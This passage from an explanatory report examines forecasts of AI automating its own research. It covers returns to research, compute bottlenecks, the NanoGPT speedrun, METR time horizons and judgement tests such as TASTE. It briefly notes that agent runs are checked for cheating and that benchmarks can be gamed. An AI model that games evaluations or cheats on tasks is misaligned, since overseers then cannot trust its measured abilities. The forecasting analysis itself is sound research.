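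A forecast has to estimate whether AI can speed up work on data as much as work on algorithms. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could find many of these improvements simply by training on different text and checking the scores. But most of the collections are selected from the same web crawl, which limits how much better they can get. New data from human experts costs money and takes time to produce. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could get around the limit on selection, but Patel and Han did not test it.

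### Reasoning, tuning and missing figures

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. But these models also use more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include, so moving work from training to answering looks like a gain in software efficiency. A fairer comparison would hold both the score and the compute per answer constant.

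Post-training is hard to assess because companies publish little about the compute it uses. Anthropic estimates the efficiency gain from post-training at threefold a year, but calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

Companies can also tune models to particular benchmarks, which raises scores without an equal improvement in other work. Ho lowers the estimate only slightly for this, because models do generalise to some extent. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have got into the training data. The order of the models barely changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6. Such problems can therefore distort a rate even when they hardly affect a ranking, because a rate depends on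 how far apart the models are.

Finally, outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated one-fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Analysts discard results like this, but many of their trend lines are still based on only a few models. MIRI left out proprietary models without good compute estimates. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author accepts this as a weakness but expects it to make the estimate too low rather than too high.

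### Why falling prices measure something else

The price of AI is much easier to observe than training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

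The cost of running a finished model can fall while training becomes less efficient. A small model trained for a long time costs less to run than a large one trained briefly, even if the large one would have needed less training compute. Patel and Han write that, to save on running costs, companies train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of training compute for models of that size.

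Prices also reflect the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can lower prices only so far, while technical progress could continue for longer.

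*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these effects and found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The decline was about threefold a year after restricting the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result beside the 2024 estimate for language models, which is also about threefold. The agreement is only weak confirmation because the 2025 result is about running models, while the 2024 estimate is about training them.

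Even the price trend depends on what the buyer is paying for. Zhu's quality-adjusted prices only about halved in a year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produced enough extra text per task to cancel out the lower price per word.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A cleaner measurement would keep the goal, the training text and the hardware the same for years and record every improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun comes close. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds that three Yale classmates set in May. In June, Wang (2026) reported a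 time of 77.34 seconds from an AI research system, about 35 times faster than the starting time two years earlier.

Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see how much time each change saved. Such detailed data is rare. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that most areas of software have only an average rate of progress over several years, which is a poor basis for estimating returns to research.

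The pace was far from steady. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near that time until July. Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months, but its speed grew only about 1.8-fold a year from January 2025 to June 2026.

Much of the early progress was catching up with published research. METR sorted the records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. The share of records based on new inventions rose from one of the first 20 to a third of the later ones.

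Training time also differs from training compute, because contestants can get more calculations per second out of the same chips. According to two analyses that METR cites, compute efficiency has grown about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019. Over seven years this comes to roughly 30- to 40-fold, far less than the 700-fold fall in training time on the same hardware. Lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient use of memory account for some of the difference.

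Patel and Han's experiment, also with small models, gave a similar rate of 1.57-fold a year. Estimates from large commercial models range from threefold to 20-fold a year. Scale, post-training, distillation and benchmark tuning could all contribute to the gap, but nobody outside the laboratories has repeated the controlled experiments at frontier scale to measure each one's effect.

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, so a technique that helps the small model may do nothing for a large one. Methods that help only at large scale will never win the contest. Some ideas do transfer: for example, Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, originated in the speedrun, and developers later used it for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest also leaves out post-training, and contestants cannot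 gain by finding better data because the training text is fixed.

The official history also lists only successes, so it does not show how much work each improvement took. By April 2026 it credited AI agents, each alongside a person, with four records. METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow but not clearly different from recent human ones, and could not tell how many attempts had failed or how much compute the agents had used. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives such figures for a related contest to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Over two weeks, coding agents made about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement.

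## Estimating the returns to research and the limits set by compute

A good estimate of r, the returns to research, requires records of both the efficiency of a kind of software and the research effort that went into it over the same years. The exponents in the growth equation can then be estimated from changes in the growth rate. Suppose research effort stays level while efficiency quadruples, and the growth rate halves. Then β is 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. If effort then doubles and the growth rate rises 1.4-fold, λ is also 0.5. Dividing λ by β gives an r of 1.

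Few fields have such records. Researchers who have only averages divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which gives r if both grew steadily. But they can't use averages to test whether the equation fits or to estimate λ and β separately.

### From chess to language models

Stockfish, a free chess program, has the best record. Its developers estimate how much stronger each new version plays. Epoch AI's researchers converted these gains into efficiency, counting a version as twice as efficient if it gained as much strength as doubling the computing time would bring. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

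For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing relevant work, so they started with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using this single data point. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates from counts of papers and also covered language models. The table combines central values and ranges from Epoch AI, Forethought and Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates.

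| Field | Type of efficiency | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition | Training compute | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | Training compute | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Training compute | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
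| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | Solving time | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | Solving time | 3.5 | Includes 1 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it barely does. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess because the data are much better. The chess figure also measures the compute needed to run a program, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory could run on its chips. The figures for image recognition and language models measure the compute needed for training. But improving a chess program may have little in common with improving a language model.

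All of these values are high compared with those for other research. Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

### The argument that r exceeds 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in March 2025, think that the estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, leaves out much of what AI research achieves. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by tuning them or giving them tools, and find ways to run them faster. These gains multiply the gains from more efficient training, and the two writers think that including them could as much as double r. New abilities could plausibly double it again, since a model that can do something new is often worth more than a cheaper version of the old one. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

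Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% per year. This gives an r of about 4. They call the assumptions questionable, and the number of working programmers is a poor guide to how many people were improving algorithms.

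All this progress happened while computing power was growing fast. Each increase in scale may have brought new easy improvements within reach, and this would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2.

Whether r exceeds 1 then depends on the upward adjustments. Without them, halving the image recognition estimate gives 0.7, so progress would slow down. With both adjustments at their largest, the result is 2.8. Some evidence supports the first adjustment. A separate analysis found that single post-training techniques often helped as much as using five times the training compute. But that finding came from particular domains, and it takes judgement to infer a doubling of r from it. Even less data supports the adjustment for new abilities.

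### What the counts miss

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argued that the data were too weak to settle the question, even though their own estimate for language models was well above 1.

Research effort is hard to measure partly because ideas spread between fields. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. This technique drew heavily on work in image recognition, which a count of papers on language would leave out. A count of staff at AI companies would leave out research at universities.

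Leaving out university research makes r look too low if that research has grown more slowly than company research, which Ho and Whitfill think is likely. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. If research effort also triples, r is 1. If effort only doubles when universities are included, r is 1.6. But counting every paper on image recognition would include much work that never helped language models, so there is no obvious correction.

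For language models, Ho and Whitfill's only measure of progress was an average growth rate, which they had to assume was constant. Reasoning models may have sped up progress, but an average would not show it.

Even perfect data on the past would leave r uncertain, because the growth equation treats better AI as a larger number of researchers. A laboratory would get little use from GPT-2, however many copies it ran. Smarter researchers could contribute far more than the equation assumes, which would raise the effective r. But if research is also meant to increase intelligence, then intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

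### Allowing for compute

Ho and Whitfill also tried a calculation based on laboratories instead of papers. It uses OpenAI's staff and compute spending since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, along with general estimates of software progress. The rates below are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Quantity | Rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
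| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3-fold |

To combine staff and compute, they weighted each by its share of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Leaving out staff who don't do research, while including pay in company shares and other research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%:

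Growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This estimate of r is already slightly below 1, and it comes from a period in which staff and compute were both growing. In a software-only explosion, AI labour grows while compute stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1 and labour contributes a third of research effort, doubling labour raises effort by only 26%, so it takes three doublings of labour to double effort. A software-only explosion therefore requires a third of r to exceed 1, and here that is about 0.32. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition.

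The exact share of compute makes little difference. With a share of 59% the result is 0.40, and with 75% it is 0.23. The growth of software efficiency matters more, but efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year, instead of threefold, to bring the result up to 1. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold, although several published ranges extend beyond thirtyfold.

Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments could also close the gap. At their largest, they would raise 0.32 fourfold, to about 1.3. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many doublings of efficiency post-training and new abilities should count as.

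Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate of r, 1.07, is similarly sensitive to how compute is counted. It divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86. Counting experimental compute as research effort raises the divisor to 1.15 and lowers the estimate to 0.80. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, and using it alone would give an r of about 0.1.

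### Two answers from the same laboratories

The threefold correction assumes that σ is exactly 1. One way to estimate σ is to look at how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2, and labour and compute are good substitutes. If compute per researcher doesn't change, σ is 0, and extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

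Whitfill and Wu applied this to a laboratory with fixed hardware and fully automated research. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

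Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated labour and compute as the inputs to research, they estimated σ at 2.58. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

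The same history can lead to both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the price of compute relative to wages falls to a tenth of its old level, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Use has risen by the square of the tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2.

Suppose the largest training run also grows 1,000-fold over the same years. Even though calculations are cheaper, an experiment as large as the largest run now costs 100 times as much as before relative to wages. Each researcher has 100 times as much compute, which is enough for only a tenth as many of these experiments. A 100-fold rise in price has led to a tenfold fall in use, so σ is 0.5.

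The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct. The simpler one has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio may be wrong for OpenAI too, because the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that research compute was nine times training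 compute, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and assumptions. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards only, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu adjust the price of compute to reflect that better algorithms get more out of each calculation. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, while the original estimate is above 1. The estimate based on frontier experiments stayed near or below 0 in all of these checks.

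### Evidence from other industries

Whitfill and Wu followed up on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson replies to critics who had relied on estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The table shows how much faster than today software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and fixed compute, if labour and compute start out equally important. Davidson uses a different parameter, converted here to σ.

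| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

A σ slightly below 1 would therefore still allow a very large acceleration. With Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89, the limit would be around 300 times today's speed.

Davidson gives several reasons why studies of factories may not transfer to AI research. In these studies, the amount of labour per unit of capital often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, so long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher. A factory might take years to reorganise, but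 AI researchers who think very fast might need only days or weeks.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, limited compute makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

The criticism of the factory data is convincing, but it leaves σ unknown and doesn't show that it is high. Davidson gets to the higher range partly by arguing that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible, which is close to guessing σ directly. He bases this argument on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited talent.

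A commenter on the article offered a better argument. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share grew. Davidson found this persuasive if the relevant input is compute itself. He thought it weaker if researchers need frontier-scale experiments, because the number of those has changed much less. The same distinction produced Whitfill and Wu's two answers.

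### Whether cheaper experiments remove the limit

Davidson's other main reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Since both inputs grow, fixed hardware no longer caps research progress.

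But removing the ceiling isn't enough to make progress accelerate. If better software makes experiments cheaper, it must have done so in the past as well, and those extra experiments were part of the research effort behind past progress. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the supply of experiments would then have grown at a rate of 2.4 (1.3 from more compute and 1.1 from better software):

Growth of research effort = 0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89

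r = 1.1 / 1.89 = 0.58

Dividing by three is no longer necessary because labour and experiments now double together. But 0.58 is still below 1, and software efficiency would again have to grow more than thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold. Davidson's reply therefore answers the claim that compute sets a hard limit but doesn't overturn Ho and Whitfill's result.

Better software also doesn't let researchers run more useful experiments if they can learn only from those that use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, but algorithms have kept improving. This is some evidence that these experiments aren't essential. However, laboratories also hired many more researchers in those years, who may have made up for having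 fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu assume that the number of frontier-scale experiments stayed constant, so their data can't help answer this question.

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could also spend a while training models of the same ability with less and less compute, instead of making them more capable. This would free up chips for experiments.

It therefore matters how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but OpenAI was predicting the performance of a method it had already chosen. Choosing between methods is harder, because the best one at small scale may not be the best at large scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so researchers who ran only a small test would have picked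 the right method but greatly underestimated its value.

Taking compute bottlenecks into account, Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing data and should run experiments instead. Their most direct proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

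Suppose compute contributes two thirds of research effort and a team gets a quarter of its usual compute. Its research effort should fall to 25% of normal if σ is 0, to 40% if σ is 1, and to 50% if labour can replace compute perfectly. Research results vary so much between teams that distinguishing these cases would take many teams. With a hundredth of the usual compute, the figures would be 1%, 5% and 34%, which are much easier to tell apart. But few companies would want to restrict their researchers that much.

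Such trials would be expensive. A trial using 1% of what OpenAI spent on salaries and research compute in 2024 would cost $17 million. Much of that money would pay for useful research anyway, so the real loss would be the progress missed by giving teams the wrong amount of compute. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu said they planned to run randomised trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed such a trial as something they wanted.

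Another proposal is to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems could also learn to filter and generate data. Patel and Han have since run a small experiment of this kind, and newer text helped more than newer recipes.

Their largest budget was 10^19 calculations, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can do in roughly seven hours and which would cost perhaps $20 in chip rental. At the same price per calculation, a run of 10^25 calculations, close to the scale of GPT-4, would cost about $20 million. The simplest useful comparison needs four runs, one for each pairing of the old or new recipe with the old or new text.

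Ho and Whitfill also want scaling studies, which test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ to believe. If small experiments reliably identify the best methods, laboratories can skip most frontier-scale experiments, and the estimate near 0 becomes much less convincing. Gundlach and colleagues did a study of this kind, but only with small models, so they had to extrapolate to larger ones.

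Testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and few organisations have that much. Those that do may already have some of the results, since OpenAI based its predictions for GPT-4 on a series of smaller models that it trained first.

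## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

A forecast depends on how much of the research effort AI can supply and on what that effort yields. Tests on research tasks give an early sign of how much AI can supply, because testers can give a model a research problem before its release, whereas a company may need months to reorganise its work around the model. If a new model solves problems that earlier models could not, AI could soon take over that sort of work, although no laboratory's records show it doing so yet.

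### Research problems as benchmarks

METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, each designed to take a human expert about eight hours. One is to make a training program run faster without changing what it does. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale, so testers can compare people and AI after any amount of time. In the first results, from November 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. People scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32.

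OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. It ranks each agent's score on the contest's original human leaderboard. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, would have won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. An AI judge checks the work against 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

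These scores are now out of date. By late 2026, the leading models could often finish software tasks several times as long as RE-Bench's eight-hour problems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the ceiling of the tests that the company had used to rule out dangerous research abilities in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague, and they said no.

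A high score on such a benchmark can be hard to interpret. METR says in a July 2026 note that most such benchmarks have no human score for comparison, or only one from people given 8 or 40 hours. Agents may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve methods that experts have already heavily optimised.

### The time horizon

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark is useful only until models master it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the length of task that a model can complete as a common scale for METR's tests.

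They began by timing people. Their 170 tasks ranged in length from 1 second to around 30 hours. Picking out the shell script in a list of four files takes 3 seconds, for example, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average less affected by one very slow attempt.

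AI agents then try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that the organisation updates, describes six runs per task, after which reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 1/2.

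If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and k is 0.86, the curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 48 minutes. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of what Kwa and colleagues found.

A horizon of 4 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

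Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold growth a year). By November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months (tenfold growth a year), according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR changed its set of tasks twice during this period, so the values below are only roughly comparable.

| Model | First estimate | 50% time horizon | Set of tasks |
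|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4.9 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | November 2026 |

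### Running out of tasks

Testers can only find the task length at which a model fails half the time if they have tasks that it fails. METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks, so METR's 12-hour estimate for it had an upper limit of about 60 hours.

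METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. In 2025, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had then reached. It also noted that the task topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps by accident.

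New tasks are expensive because people have to do them as well as models. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In the 2025 study, only about half of the attempts at one large group of tasks succeeded. If that held for the new tasks and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, getting two successes per task would take about 6,400 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost nearly $1 million. The work also takes time, and at the current pace the length of tasks models can complete would quadruple in about seven months.

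Longer tasks may not be hard enough either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The results were imperfect, but the work would have taken a person weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, which seems to affect agents' success more than length does.

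METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a new set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the original set, and others are open-ended and require judgement. To avoid much of the cost of timing people, METR mostly estimated how long they would take. The horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the model's performance.

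### How much errors in the horizon matter

Even measured human times are uncertain. METR calculated in March 2026 that correcting for noise in them might lower the leading models' time horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR underestimates horizons by averaging only successful human attempts, since people who gave up might have needed much longer. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

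The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and distort the trend. This possible bias remains untested.

A forecast of when AI will reach a given time horizon depends much more on the doubling time than on the present horizon. Going from a 40-hour work week to a 167-hour work month takes about two doublings, or seven and a half months at the latest rate. If the estimate of the present horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by only about four months. In 2025, using a slower growth rate, Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach the month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

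AI time horizons can double at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete rises unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase early in the trend, so some of the earlier growth may overstate how much they improved.

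### What an agent achieves for the same money

The time horizon scores each task as pass or fail and sets no common budget for people and agents. Much AI research has no pass mark, since researchers try to make training a little cheaper or a model a little better, and can always spend more. For such problems, METR's July 2026 note proposes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

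METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for a given amount of money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. For the human estimate, it interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started agents from a record of about 86 seconds, gave them chips to run experiments, and tracked the best improvement they had found at each level of spending. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

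If an agent finds a 1.2% improvement and then gets stuck, its expenditure horizon is $3,000, because people would need to spend $3,000 to match it. The horizon is the same whether the agent spent $500 or $2,000 to get there.

After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons ranging from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains in the best runs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise, and they disappeared when METR tested the code again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's organisers would accept only about 70% of the changes from the best models. At METR's price for human work, a $3,000 horizon amounts to cutting about one second from the training time.

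A laboratory may gain little from running a cheap agent again and again. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks the apples there, leaving few for a second run. Such an agent outperforms people on a small budget but falls behind on a large one, as agents did in the early RE-Bench and PaperBench results.

The estimate of what people achieve comes from only two interviews and an AI model's rough guesses about how much work past records took. METR expects comparisons between models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts. The result covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either one separately. The result would also be unrepresentative if the developer had trained its model on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this.

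If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Choosing good research

In all of these tests, someone else chose the problem. Researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve an experiment and when to believe a result. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave it a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with these insights, implement them and test them. But the model was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, did too little to test its hypotheses, and drew overconfident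 conclusions.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement directly in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would get 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points. The best model was therefore clearly worse than humans, and it may not have been better than guessing.

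Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models program much better than their predecessors, so getting better at carrying out research doesn't seem to have made them much better at choosing what research to do. However, the test is too small to show whether their judgement has got worse or just failed to improve.

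The labels in TASTE are experts' opinions, and people often disagree with them. A model could in principle lose points for being right when the experts were wrong. The 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues instead used benchmark results to decide which of two ideas was better. Testing safety proposals this way would require carrying out both projects in each pair, and people might still disagree about which had been more useful.

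METR's November update also includes tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff rate the designs. The staff found none of them useful, but the ratings improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

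Training may explain part of this gap. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, so there is much less to train on. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

### From test scores to research productivity

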